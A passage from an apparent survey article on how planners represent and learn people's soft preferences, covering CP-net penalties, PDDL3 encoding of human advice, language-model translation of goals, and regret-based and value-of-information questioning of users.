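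Sohrabi and McIlraith built a planner, HTNPREF, that uses optimistic values much as PPLAN does, and proved that the plans it returns are optimal. It searches only plans that follow the methods in the model, so it can find a traveller's favourite way of arranging a trip only if the model includes that way as a method.

### Conditional preference networks

People often state conditional preferences without numbers, as in "If it rains, I prefer the museum to the park." A conditional preference network, or CP-net, collects such statements. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues, 2003) explains that each statement holds "all else being equal". The rain statement compares two rainy days that are identical except that one includes the museum and the other the park. It gives no information about dry days, or about whether the museum is worth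 missing lunch for.

The network is a graph with a node for each choice and an arrow from one choice to another if the first affects the visitor's preference about the second. Suppose that on a rainy day the visitor prefers the museum to the park. After the museum, they prefer sandwiches to soup for lunch, but after a wet walk in the park they prefer soup. In the afternoon, they prefer a concert to a film, whatever they did earlier. The graph has an arrow from the morning's choice to lunch, and no arrows to or from the afternoon's choice.

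These statements can be chained. Leaving the afternoon aside, sandwiches after the museum are better than soup after the museum, which is better than soup after the park because those two days differ only in the morning's choice. Soup after the park is better than sandwiches after the park. The first day therefore ranks above the last, even though the visitor never compared them.

The network can't rank every pair of days. A day with the museum, sandwiches and a film has the better morning, while one with the park, soup and a concert has the better afternoon. Nothing the visitor said settles which they would choose, so the two are incomparable. A cost function gives each day a number, so it must rank one above the other or score them equally.

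Calling two days equally good is different from leaving them incomparable. A day of the museum, soup and a film is also incomparable with a day of the park, soup and a concert. If the two were equally good, replacing the soup after the museum with sandwiches would make the first day better than the second. In the network, they are still incomparable after this improvement.

### Turning a network into penalties

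Domshlak and colleagues wanted to combine a customer's conditional preferences with a manufacturer's hard and soft constraints on which product features can go together. They turn a CP-net into penalties by weighting each choice, starting with those that don't affect any others, which each get a weight of 1. For any other choice, they multiply the weight of each choice it directly affects by that choice's number of options, then add the results. In the visitor's network, lunch and the afternoon each get a weight of 1. The morning affects lunch, which has two options, so the morning's weight is 1 × 2 = 2.

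If a plan takes the less preferred option for a choice, it gets a penalty equal to that choice's weight. With more than two options, the penalty increases with each step down the ranking. The eight possible days have the following penalties.

| Morning | Lunch | Afternoon | Penalties | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Museum | Sandwiches | Concert | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Museum | Sandwiches | Film | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 |
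| Museum | Soup | Concert | 0 + 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Museum | Soup | Film | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Park | Soup | Concert | 2 + 0 + 0 | 2 |
| Park | Soup | Film | 2 + 0 + 1 | 3 |
| Park | Sandwiches | Concert | 2 + 1 + 0 | 3 |
| Park | Sandwiches | Film | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 |

The morning preference needs the higher weight because the choice of morning activity changes which lunch the visitor prefers. Replacing the park with the museum while keeping the soup satisfies the morning preference but violates the lunch preference. If both weights were 1, the two days would tie, although the visitor's statements imply that the museum day is better.

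Domshlak and colleagues proved that whenever the network ranks one outcome above another, the better one gets the lower penalty. Penalties also make two outcomes much easier to compare, because the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of choices. With the network alone, working out whether one outcome is better than another is NP-hard, even if the arrows form no loops, because it can require a long chain of statements.

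In exchange, the penalties add rankings that the visitor never gave. The day with the museum, sandwiches and a film now beats the one with the park, soup and a concert, with a total penalty of 1 against 2. Other incomparable days become ties, such as the two with a total of 1. The totals don't show which rankings came from the visitor and which from the method, so a system that might ask the visitor about the gaps also has to keep the original network.

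The researchers also tried comparing the choices in a fixed order, with each choice coming before those it affects. This also keeps all the network's rankings, but it leaves no ties between different outcomes. If lunch comes before the afternoon, sandwiches and a film after the museum beat soup and a concert. They lose if the afternoon comes first, though the visitor expressed no preference between the two outcomes. Domshlak and colleagues consider the penalties the gentler approximation, because a tie still leaves the choice to the user.

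Their method requires a network without loops. Suppose someone prefers a film after a big lunch and a concert after a light one, but also prefers a light lunch before a film and a big one before a concert. Starting with a big lunch and a film, they would switch to a light lunch, then to the concert, then to a big lunch, and then back to the film. Each switch is an improvement, so no cost function can represent these preferences, because the penalty would have to fall four times and end where it started.

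Even without loops, a CP-net doesn't show how much extra action cost the visitor would accept for a better day. Multiplying every penalty by ten would still fit everything the visitor said, but, as with the ratings for interest, it could change which plan the planner chooses once action costs are added.

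## How many of people's wishes can be written in a planner's language

The methods so far start from a wish that somebody has already written as a formula. Kim, Banks and Shah (2017), in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users’ High-level Strategies*, tested how often wishes can be written this way. They collected 72 pieces of planning advice in people's own words, tried to write each one as a PDDL3 preference, and succeeded with 53 (74%).

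### Advice from 36 people, encoded by hand

The 36 participants, mostly students, each worked on two problems from a planning competition. In one, planes carry passengers between cities and burn more or less fuel depending on their speed. In the other, satellites turn, calibrate their instruments and take images. A third of the participants had versions where the cost was the number of actions, a third had versions with quantities such as fuel, and the rest had versions where actions take time. They saw maps and tables instead of PDDL, and had 30 minutes to write down a strategy and a plan, of which they spent about six on the strategy.

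Two experimenters who knew PDDL translated the strategies, at about three minutes each. Four of their encodings look like this, with the advice reworded and the code lightly tidied:

| Advice | Preference |
| --- | --- |
| Use plane1 as much as possible | `(forall (?p - person ?a - aircraft) (always (imply (in ?p ?a) (= ?a plane1))))` |
| Get all the passengers together in city2 | `(sometime (forall (?p - person) (at ?p city2)))` |
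| If plane3 goes to city1, it should also go to city2 | `(sometime-after (at plane3 city1) (at plane3 city2))` |
| Once a satellite holds 500 units of data, it has 5 time units to turn to the ground station | `(forall (?sat - satellite) (always-within 5 (>= (data ?sat) 500) (pointing ?sat groundstation)))` |

Even these successful encodings change the advice a little. One replaces "as much as possible" with "always", so once a passenger has flown on another plane, flying on it again adds no further penalty. The encoding of the advice about plane3 requires the visit to city2 to come after the visit to city1, though the advice doesn't mention an order.

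The figure of 53 also includes advice that could be encoded only after the experimenters changed the planning model. Fifteen encodings needed new state variables. For example, one participant wanted fewer than five calibrations in total, but the model didn't count calibrations. The fix is to add a counter that starts at zero and increases by 1 with each calibration, then state a preference for keeping it below five.

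Another 13 encodings changed the cost function. For advice such as making fewer flights, the experimenters added the number of flights to this function with a weight of 1. In their example, one flight then counts as much as one unit of time or a third of a unit of fuel, but the advice doesn't specify these ratios.

Kim and colleagues don't say how much these two groups overlap, but between 25 and 38 of the 72 pieces of advice must have fitted the original model and cost function. A user unable to change either could therefore have expressed between a third and just over half of the advice.

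The other 19 were too vague to encode. One participant wrote "try to make all trips continuous", and another mentioned passing by "bottlenecks". The experimenters couldn't match these words to anything in the problem.

### Whether the advice improved the plans

Kim and colleagues gave each strategy a weight of 20% of the problem's estimated cost, split evenly if the strategy needed several preferences. They ran the planner for 30 minutes with and without the advice, then scored both plans on the original cost function, leaving out the penalties. The table shows the average costs.

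| Problem | Planner alone | Planner with advice | People's own plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planes, number of actions | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 |
| Planes, with quantities | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 |
| Planes, with durations | 806 | 707 | 656 |
| Satellites, number of actions | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Satellites, with quantities | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 |
| Satellites, with durations | 51 | 46 | 40.3 |

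The reported average improvement of 12.6% covers only the four problems with quantities or durations. The average across all six problems is about 8%. Plans got worse only in the satellite problem that counted actions, where the planner had already found an optimal plan with 43 actions. Four of the ten strategies for that problem also produced 43-action plans, and the other six produced longer ones.

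People's advice seems to have conveyed only part of what they had in mind. In the plane problem with quantities, their own plans cost less than half as much as the plans the planner made with their advice. The advice made the planner's plans more like people's own in all six problems, but they still contained only 21% to 59% of the same actions.

Kim and colleagues also varied the weights from 1% to 50% of the estimated cost, and the plans changed little. This result may not hold for preferences in general, so weights may still need to be chosen carefully. Kim and colleagues had offered a $25 prize for the lowest-cost plan, so participants gave advice on reducing a cost that the planner was already trying to reduce. If one of the lowest-cost plans follows the advice, the extra cost of following it, $D-C$, is zero, and any positive weight is enough to make the planner follow it.

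When granting a wish would raise the plan's cost, the weight given to that wish matters. Suppose an operator wants to spare an ageing instrument in the satellite problem whose plan costs about 200, and sparing it would add 30. A weight of 1% sets the penalty for using the instrument at 2, so the planner would use it anyway. A weight of 20% raises the penalty to 40, so the planner would spare it. The scoring would still rate the plan that spares the instrument as worse, because the score doesn't include the benefit to the operator.

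The weight can matter even for advice about cost. In the problem with the 43-action plan, a weight of 1% gives a penalty of 0.43, which is less than the cost of one action, so an optimal planner would return a 43-action plan whatever the advice. At 20%, the penalty is 8.6, and the planner would add up to eight actions to follow bad advice. Kim and colleagues' planners didn't guarantee optimal plans, which may have hidden this effect.

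### Wishes about things missing from the model

In *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, Singh, Miller and Reid (2021) adapted the experiment to wishes that the planner's cost function didn't cover. Their 24 participants supervised drones that photograph ships, visit sites and deliver pallets. In each of six tasks, they saw a plan and then learned of something missing from the planning model, such as fog, a headwind or a hostile ship with missiles.

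The planner's vocabulary didn't include fog, but it did include the cells of the map, so a wish to avoid fog could be expressed as a preference for no photographs in the foggy cells. Another participant wanted to switch a drone off, which the model also didn't allow. The researchers encoded this as preferences that the drone always stay in one place and never photograph the targets.

Singh and colleagues scored the plans with a second model that included the news, so plans that avoided the fog scored higher. The participants' preferences improved the average score by about 10%, and only 9 of the 144 responses brought no improvement. In the fog task, the planner's new plans scored slightly higher than the participants' own. Many participants had sent the drone on a detour to take its photograph, but their written preferences ruled out only the foggy cells, so the planner found a shorter route.

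When a planner's model lacks a concept, people can often work around the gap by connecting the concept to something the model includes, but the resulting preference doesn't preserve the reason for the wish. For example, someone who doesn't want photographs taken in fog can name the cells where the fog is. If the fog drifts, the preference will rule out photographs in clear air and allow them in fog until somebody notices and names the new cells.

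### Goals that the model cannot express

Researchers did the encoding in both studies, but a product for ordinary users would need to automate it. Language models are the obvious candidates. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models on 90 goals written by employees of a company that uses planners to test video games. More than half the goals came from people who had never used PDDL and hadn't seen the planning models.

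The researchers chose 90 goals, only 45 of which could be expressed with the given planning models. Because they set this split themselves, it doesn't show how often people's goals are inexpressible. For each goal, a language model had to write the PDDL or explain why it couldn't.

The six models were right for 92% (GPT-4.1) to 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the goals. All six date from 2025, and current models would probably do better. Some of the expressible goals were also easy to translate, such as parking a named car at a named kerb with another named car behind it.

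In this test, each language model wrongly rejected between zero and three of the 45 goals that the planning model can express. The tester sees these rejections and can rephrase the goal. The language models also wrote formal goals for two to four of the 45 goals that the planning model can't express. This mistake is worse, because the tester may never find out about it.

For example, one goal that could not be expressed was to eliminate an opponent with a shotgun. A language model might leave out the shotgun and write a goal that only requires the opponent to be eliminated. The planner could then find a valid plan that uses a pistol, and the tester would believe that the shotgun worked. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025), a survey of nearly 80 works, describes the same problem more generally. Language models can produce planning files that a planner solves without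 difficulty, but it is often unclear whether the files match what people wanted.

An early version of Balyo and colleagues' prompt produced many false translations of this kind. They added a warning that some goals can't be expressed, and listed four possible reasons:

- The type of planning can't represent the goal.
- The planning model has no matching facts or quantities.
- The necessary objects don't exist.
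- The goal is too ambiguous.

The prompt also included instructions for rejecting a goal with a fixed phrase followed by a short explanation. Balyo and colleagues say this reduced the errors, but they don't give the earlier error rate. They also didn't check the explanations, so a rejection counted as correct even if the reason was wrong.

*TripScore* (2025) gives an example of a mistranslated request. A traveller to Beijing had a meeting all day and wanted to rest on Thursday. The system treated "Meeting" and "Rest" as the names of attractions the traveller had to visit. Since no such attractions existed, the solver reported that no trip was possible.

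If the system had treated these wishes as preferences, it would have found a trip, but the error would have been harder to notice. Every plan would have received the same penalty for missing an attraction that doesn't exist, so the traveller would have got the same itinerary as if they had never mentioned the rest day, with no error message.

### Why some wishes fail to translate

Balyo and colleagues' list of inexpressible goals suggests several reasons why a goal can't be expressed, though they don't give a reason for each one. Often the model's vocabulary is too small. Their model of a shooting game covers weapons, ammunition and health, so it can't express a request to go through a portal, hide under a staircase or jump ten times. Someone can extend the model, as Kim and colleagues did for 15 pieces of advice, but they have to change the actions as well as add the preference. The planner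 may also not support the new quantities.

Sometimes a planner's language can express a wish, but the system lacks the facts to act on it. For *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) asked 64 employees of a technology company to record their preferences while they scheduled meetings. One had to meet before picking up a child, and another had a colleague whose real working hours differed from those in the calendar. A scheduling program can represent "before three o'clock", but it can't work out from a work calendar when school ends.

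Ambiguous words are a different problem, because a larger vocabulary may only add possible meanings. Balyo and colleagues listed "Build an army of 5 tanks" as inexpressible because "tank" was deliberately ambiguous, as the game has both pulse tanks and hover tanks. The system has to guess or ask the user which kind they want.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a paper on translating software requirements into temporal logic, found that ambiguity and missing context were the most common causes of failure. One example was "as soon as possible", which has no formal definition. A cost function can handle this phrase better than a hard constraint can, by adding a penalty for each minute of delay, though someone still has to decide how large that penalty should be.

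Balyo and colleagues counted "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as expressible. The 40,000 resources can go in the goal, but "as fast as possible" belongs in the cost function, which the language models weren't supposed to write. A translation could therefore count as correct while leaving out the soft preference for speed.

Other goals don't fit the type of planning in use. The planning models in this test had no clock, so they couldn't express the goal of harvesting 10,000 resources within 20 minutes. A planner that supports PDDL3's deadline operator could accept this goal. Such a planner still couldn't test whether one rifleman beats another half the time, because that involves probabilities. It also couldn't directly test whether a rifleman takes longer than a rocket launcher to destroy a tank, because that compares two separate fights and a PDDL3 preference is a condition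 on a single plan.

Testers also wanted to check that a player can't shoot without ammunition. This is a claim about every possible plan, so it can't be written as the goal of a single plan. A tester could instead have the planner search for a plan in which the player shoots without ammunition. If the planner proves that none exists, the rule holds in the planning model, though the game might still have a bug.

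### Tests with preferences instead of hard goals

Balyo and colleagues tested only hard goals about the final state. Preferences often concern the whole plan, and they also need a weight or a priority. Burns, Hughes and Sycara (2024), in *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance*, tested translating feedback about the whole plan, but they imposed the translations as hard constraints. Their main scenario was clearing debris from waterways after a disaster. They used GPT-4 to translate 277 pieces of feedback into PDDL3 and checked whether the resulting plans followed the feedback.

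Only 32% did, and only 6% did in a second scenario with satellites. The results depended heavily on the request. GPT-4's translations led to correct plans for 28 of 30 versions of a request that all vessels end at the dock, but for none of the 30 versions of a request that step 6 happen before step 5.

Burns and colleagues then tried small variations on each translation and used a trained neural network to judge which plans matched the feedback. This raised the success rates to 48% and 34%. But the network also made mistakes, and for the dock request, the number of correct plans fell from 28 to 3. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures are a better guide to which requests are difficult than to what current models can do.

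Lawless and colleagues came closer to testing preferences as people state them. Their diary study collected 211 preferences, 54% of which were about the time or day of a meeting. Their system, MeetMate, first checks whether it has the information to handle a preference. If so, it writes a short program that tests whether a proposed time satisfies the preference.

GPT-4 was worse at recognising which preferences the system could handle than at translating them into programs. Its judgements about what the system could handle were right about 80% of the time. When the programs ran, about 96% of the time slots they accepted satisfied the preference, and they accepted 94% of the slots that satisfied it.

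*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) found a similar weakness with software requirements. A language model judged whether each requirement was formally checkable and was right 88.7% of the time, but it wrongly accepted five of the about 19 requirements that were uncheckable. The total of 19 is inferred from the paper's percentages.

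MeetMate also ranks preferences by priority, for example putting "need" above "if possible", and turns the ranking into weights. Lawless and colleagues measured the accuracy of the check and the programs but not of the priorities, so their results don't show how well the system captured the soft part of a preference.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how accurately language models turn people's own soft preferences into PDDL3. The chat system in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* can reject a wish that its vocabulary can't express, but nobody has tested how often it does so correctly. *U-Define* (2026) avoids part of the problem by formally verifying only hard rules and leaving soft ones to a language model.

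*ASTOR* tests the translation of soft constraints into mathematical optimisation models rather than PDDL. For its nurse-rostering problems, the researchers took published requests with numerical weights and put the weights into words. Each request already had a formal version, so this test can't measure how often a language model invents a formula for a wish that has none.

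## Learning the weights by asking the user

Once a wish has a formula, it still needs a weight. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people find it extremely difficult to put precise numbers on how strongly they want something. But a user's choice between two plans puts a bound on the weights, as it did in the warehouse. The system can stop asking once all the weights that remain possible lead to the same plan, or to plans that are almost equally good.

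### A choice as an inequality

Suppose the visitor sees the plans "museum only" and "both" with their costs, and picks "museum only". Let $m$ and $g$ be the weights of the museum and the gallery. If the visitor picks the plan with the higher net benefit, then

$$m-4>m+g-12,\quad\text{so}\quad g<8$$

The gallery's weight is therefore less than 8, its break-even value. The museum's weight cancels out because both plans include the museum, so this choice gives no information about it. Choosing "museum only" over "gallery only" would give $m-4>g-8$, or $g<m+4$. This limits how far the gallery's weight can exceed the museum's, but doesn't limit either weight by itself.

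Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, write the general case with vectors. $\Phi(A)$ lists the features of plan $A$, such as which sights it includes and what it costs, and $w$ contains a weight for each feature. Choosing plan $A$ over plan $B$ then means

$$w\cdot(\Phi(A)-\Phi(B))>0$$

In the day trip, fixing the weight of cost at −1 puts all the other weights in units of cost.

### Recommending a plan while the weights are uncertain

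Suppose the museum is worth 10 and the visitor's answers so far put the gallery's worth between 5 and 10. The best plan depends on where in this range the gallery's worth lies.

| Plan | Net benefit if the gallery is worth 5 | Net benefit if it is worth 10 | Largest possible loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Museum only | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 8 | 3 |

"Museum only" loses most if the gallery is worth 10, because seeing both would have given 8 instead of 6. "Both" loses most if the gallery is worth 5. Regan and Boutilier recommend the plan with the smaller worst loss, which here is "museum only". This rule is called minimax regret. If $W$ is the set of weights that fit the answers so far, and $u_w(\pi)$ is the net benefit of plan $\pi$ under weights $w$, the plan's maximum regret is

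$$\text{MR}(\pi)=\max_{w\in W}\Big(\max_{\pi'}u_w(\pi')-u_w(\pi)\Big)$$

The rule picks the plan for which this number is smallest. Whichever weights in $W$ are the true ones, no other plan can beat the recommended one by more than this number.

Most earlier work used a more cautious rule, maximin, which picks the plan with the highest net benefit in its own worst case. Suppose the gallery's worth lies between 7 and 20. "Museum only" always gives 6 and "both" gives 5 at worst, so maximin picks "museum only", although the visitor could lose 12 by following that plan. Minimax regret picks "both" because the visitor could lose at most 1 by following it.

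### Choosing the next question

Regan and Boutilier ask yes-or-no questions that split a weight's range in half. If the gallery's weight is between 5 and 10, the system would ask whether the gallery is worth at least 7.5. If the visitor says no, "museum only" is the best plan for every remaining weight, and the system can stop. If the visitor says yes, the recommendation changes to "both", which can now fall short of the best plan by at most 0.5. Asking about 8, the break-even weight, would settle the choice whatever the answer, so a system that has already computed that weight could ask one fewer question.

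When several weights are uncertain, the system also has to decide which one to ask about. Regan and Boutilier's rule multiplies each weight's range by how often the recommended plan, or the rival that could beat it by the most, would collect that reward. The system then asks about the weight with the largest product. This works better than choosing the widest range. Suppose the town also has a castle, which is worth between 0 and 20 and costs 25 to visit. Its range is the widest, but no answer would put it in the plan. Neither plan includes the castle, so the system asks about the gallery. The rule can still pick an unhelpful question. If the museum's worth were also uncertain, say between 8 and 20, the system would ask about the museum, even though both plans include it and its weight cancels out.

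They tested this on simulated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, in which actions had uncertain outcomes. The system found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. By the end, the ranges still had 68% of their original total width. Always asking about the widest range reduced this to 16% but lowered the regret more slowly. The better rule's questions therefore narrowed the weights less but helped more in choosing a plan.

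Even 50 questions would be too many for most visitors. In Regan and Boutilier's more realistic test, which divided computing resources between servers, the servers would supply the answers. Each answer requires a lot of computation, so asking fewer questions still matters, even though no person has to answer them.

### Allowing for wrong answers

Regan and Boutilier's method treats every answer as exact. Suppose the gallery is really worth 9, but the visitor hastily says it is worth less than 7.5. The system discards every higher value, recommends "museum only" and calculates that no other plan could be better, although another plan would be worth 1 more to the visitor.

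Tung and colleagues instead assume that people usually pick the better plan, and make more mistakes when the plans are close. If $R$ is a plan's total value, the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose the gallery is equally likely to be worth 6 or 9 to the visitor, who picks "museum only" over "both". A visitor who values the gallery at 6 would do this 88% of the time, and one who values it at 9 would do it 27% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is worth 6 rises from 50% to 77%. A second such answer raises it to 91%, provided the visitor's mistakes are independent. Asking the same question twice may not help much, because someone who misread it once may misread it again.

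### Learning a household robot's soft constraints

Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, used a similar model of mistakes to test how well a household robot could learn from choices between two plans. Robots often learn a single reward function that mixes what a task requires with how the user would like it done, but Narcomey and colleagues separate the two. The designers write the requirements as a hard goal in PDDL, since they usually know them in advance and the requirements stay fixed. The robot learns only the preferences, which vary from user to user, and treats them as soft constraints.

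In their tests, a simulated robot sets a table. A user's preference has three parts: whether cupboards and other containers should end up open or closed, how many of them the robot should operate, and in what order it should do its tasks. Each part has a short list of options, which can include no preference, and a complete preference is one option from each list.

The robot learns from ten pairs of plans. For each pair, the user picks the better plan or says that neither is better. A neural network takes in the pairs and the answers and outputs a probability for each option in each list. The output is probabilistic because a choice can have several explanations. If one plan closes the cupboards and serves snacks before setting out the dishes, and the other does neither, a user who picks the first may care about the cupboards, the order, or both.

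To train the network, the researchers generated about 2.6 million examples with known preferences. They grouped examples with identical questions and answers and counted how often each option occurred in each group. If three quarters of the simulated users in a group wanted the cupboards closed, the network's target for "closed" was 0.75. Training then brought the network's probabilities closer to these targets.

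The simulated users chose a plan $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\,\text{cost}(\xi)}$, where a lower cost means a better match with their preference and a lower $\beta$ means more mistakes. If two plans differ in cost by 1, a user with $\beta=1$ picks the better one 73% of the time, and a user with $\beta=0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. The table shows how often two methods got all three parts of the preference right. The first method picks at random among the preferences that fit every answer, and the second uses a network trained on answers with a few mistakes.

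| Mistakes in the answers | Random consistent preference | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 68% |
| Few (β = 10) | 53% | 65% |
| Typical (β = 1) | 7% | 22% |
| Many (β = 0.5) | 6% | 17% |

The simple method works best when every answer is right, but one mistake can rule out the true preference. The network is less affected by mistakes, yet at the level of error the researchers call typical, it identifies the whole preference for only about one user in five. The robot used a preset list of questions, so choosing them might help. The researchers haven't yet tested the method with real people.

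The method also identifies which preferences a user has but gives them all the same fixed importance instead of learning weights. Suppose every cupboard is open, and the user wants them closed but also wants the robot to operate as few cupboards as possible. How much each preference matters to the user should determine which one the robot prioritises and how much extra time it spends on either.

### Asking only where the planner is uncertain

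A planner can also ask only when its search reaches a difficult decision. Das, Odom and colleagues (2018), in *Preference-Guided Planning*, built an HTN planner, PGPlanner, that asks an expert which method to use for a task when it can't decide. The expert's advice guides the search towards a short plan but doesn't define which plan is best, so it isn't the kind of preference a cost function contains.

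For each task, PGPlanner goes through these steps:

1. It simulates a few steps with each available method. $L$ is the length of the resulting plan, and $D$ is the number of goal facts still missing.
2. It gives each method a score of $1/D+1/L+A$, where $A$ is the number of pieces of advice for the method minus the number against it.
3. It turns the scores into probabilities $p(m)$, which are proportional to $e^{\text{score}(m)}$.
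4. It calculates the entropy $\sum_m p(m)\log(1/p(m))$, which is highest when all the methods are equally likely. If the entropy is above 0.5, it asks the expert and scores the methods again.
5. It tries the most probable method first, and goes back to the others if that one fails.

When PGPlanner is choosing between two methods and calculates entropy with natural logarithms, it asks the expert unless one method has a probability of at least about 80%. Suppose both methods start at 50%, and the expert recommends one and advises against the other. Their probabilities become 88% and 12%, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.37, and the planner continues.

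The advice takes the form of an if-then rule, so it can cover later decisions too. For example, when the planner has to clear a block with others on top, the expert might say that if there is space on the table, the planner should put blocks there instead of stacking them elsewhere.

Das and colleagues tested PGPlanner on 190 problems from 12 domains, including planetary rovers, satellites, card games and stacking blocks. They compared it with planners that got all the advice in advance, requested it at random moments, or got none. In every domain, PGPlanner solved the most problems within ten minutes and found the shortest plans on average. When advice applied to a decision, it changed the decision 87% of the time if PGPlanner had requested it and 77% if the expert had given it in advance. In two problems about moving goods between depots, advice given in advance made the plans much longer.

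The researchers acted as the experts themselves, and they knew how the planner worked. The results show that well-timed advice from someone with that knowledge is useful, but not that an ordinary user could give it. PGPlanner also uses the advice without checking that it is good.

### When a question is worth asking

Some uncertainty about the user's preferences makes no difference to the plan. Suppose the gallery is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. Asking the user would remove that uncertainty, but "museum only" is the best plan either way, so the answer has no value.

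Now suppose it is equally likely to be worth 6 or 12. Without asking, the planner does best by choosing "both", with an average net benefit of (4 + 10) / 2 = 7. With the answer, it can choose "museum only" in the first case and "both" in the second, for an average of (6 + 10) / 2 = 8. The question is therefore worth 1, and the planner should ask it only if the time and annoyance reduce the visitor's benefit by less than that.

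*Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning*, by Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, treats each question as an action with its own cost. In their example, a robot tour guide can ask whether a tourist likes social activities. A pub visit is worth 40 if the tourist does and 20 if not. The plan branches on the answer, and the robot can wait to ask until the question becomes relevant during the tour.

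Their planner turns each question into two ordinary actions, one for each answer. This lets the planner choose the answer that suits its plan. For example, it could send the tourist to the pub, assume that they like social activities, and never ask. Lindsay and colleagues prevent this by giving the pub a lower worth, such as the average of 30, until the robot has asked. They then use Keyder and Geffner's approach to turn these worths into action costs. In tests with synthetic users in four domains, asking questions reduced total cost by 7% to 10% compared with a planner that used average worths and never asked.

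Somebody still has to decide how annoying a question is, which may be as hard to quantify as the worth of the gallery. Even a rough figure stops the system from asking about things that hardly matter. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) applies the same principle to a robot with a series of tasks. The robot asks about a preference only if the expected cost of the new plan, plus the cost of asking, is lower than the cost of the current plan.

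*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this to assistants based on language models. Its method, REVOIR, generates several guesses about what the user might want, simulates the answers to a possible question, and estimates how much the answer would improve its plan. In simulated cooking tasks, users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of them, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. With examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. The users were simulated here too, so the results don't show how many questions real people would tolerate.

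REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when combined with a follow-up. *Preference Construction* (2025) describes a method that simulates whole sequences of questions and answers before choosing the next question.

Choosing between plans can also be less work than other ways of teaching a robot. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered such questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for people in an earlier study who taught the robot by moving it by hand.

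### Preferences that form while people look at plans

All these methods assume that users already have preferences for the system to discover. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, argue that people often find out which trade-offs they would accept only when they see the options. A traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 might accept 3.3 if the meals were much cheaper, but wouldn't think to mention it.

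The researchers tested different ways of using ten pieces of feedback on 88 trip-planning problems with simulated travellers. With the original request, the planner found an acceptable plan 12% of the time. Asking about preferences first raised this to 22%. Showing travellers plans that broke their stated conditions, one plan at a time, raised it to 35%. The rate would have been 55% if the request had included one suitable trade-off, which the researchers knew but the system had to discover.

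The simulated travellers had fixed preferences and judged every plan exactly. The experiment therefore supports showing people plans to uncover preferences they haven't stated, but, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show what happens if people change their preferences as they look at plans. If they do, the weights a system learns could depend on which plans it happened to show.

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets users revise their wishes directly. A clinician planning radiation treatment for cervical cancer might aim to cover more than 95% of the tumour, with 90% as the strict minimum, while keeping the dose to the bladder below a strict limit. If every plan with 95% coverage comes close to the bladder limit, the clinician can lower the coverage target and look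 at new plans.

The system treats each target the clinician gives as an imprecise measurement of a fixed, true target. If the clinician starts with 95% and later says 92%, the system's estimate ends up between the two. That makes sense if 95% was a rough guess. If the clinician has changed their mind, only the 92% should count, but the system can't distinguish the two cases.

Even consistent choices may be a poor guide to what helps the user. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) argues that the plans people prefer often aren't the ones that help them most. In its user study, comparing two plans beforehand made no clear difference to how accurately or quickly people then solved problems.

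### Using the weights for a new problem

A learned weight can remain useful when the price of a gallery visit changes, but how much the user values the visit can also change, for example if they saw the gallery yesterday.

A system can handle some of these changes by learning conditions along with the preferences. *ADAPT* (2025), the benchmark that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used for the cooking tasks, includes preferences such as using an espresso machine if there is one and making pour-over coffee otherwise. But each condition gives the system more to learn, so it may have to ask more questions.

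Other weights don't appear in the original problem. A delivery robot that asks only about routes over asphalt and grass learns nothing about gravel, so Tung and colleagues' system also asks about imaginary environments. It takes several sets of weights that fit the answers so far, plans the best route for each, and looks for the pair of routes whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty. It repeats this with different types of ground and asks the most informative question it finds.

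In their user study, 25 people answered six questions for each of two tasks. The researchers then measured the correlation between the values from the learned weights and the true values, where 1 is perfect. The median was 0.97 for a robot carrying a cup over a cluttered table and 0.78 for the delivery robot, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for the better of two other methods. Participants also rated the questions as less mentally demanding. However, the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so that they would have true weights for comparison. People with their own, less definite preferences might answer less consistently.

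## Language models that turn requests into weights

A traveller who asks for "a relaxed day with good food" states two soft preferences but gives no numbers. A system could learn how to weight them by asking the traveller to compare plans. It could also have a language model estimate the weights from the request, so that the traveller only has to write a sentence. Researchers have tried using language models this way mostly on trip planning, where people describe what they want in ordinary words and a program can calculate how long a route takes.

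### Requests turned into hard constraints

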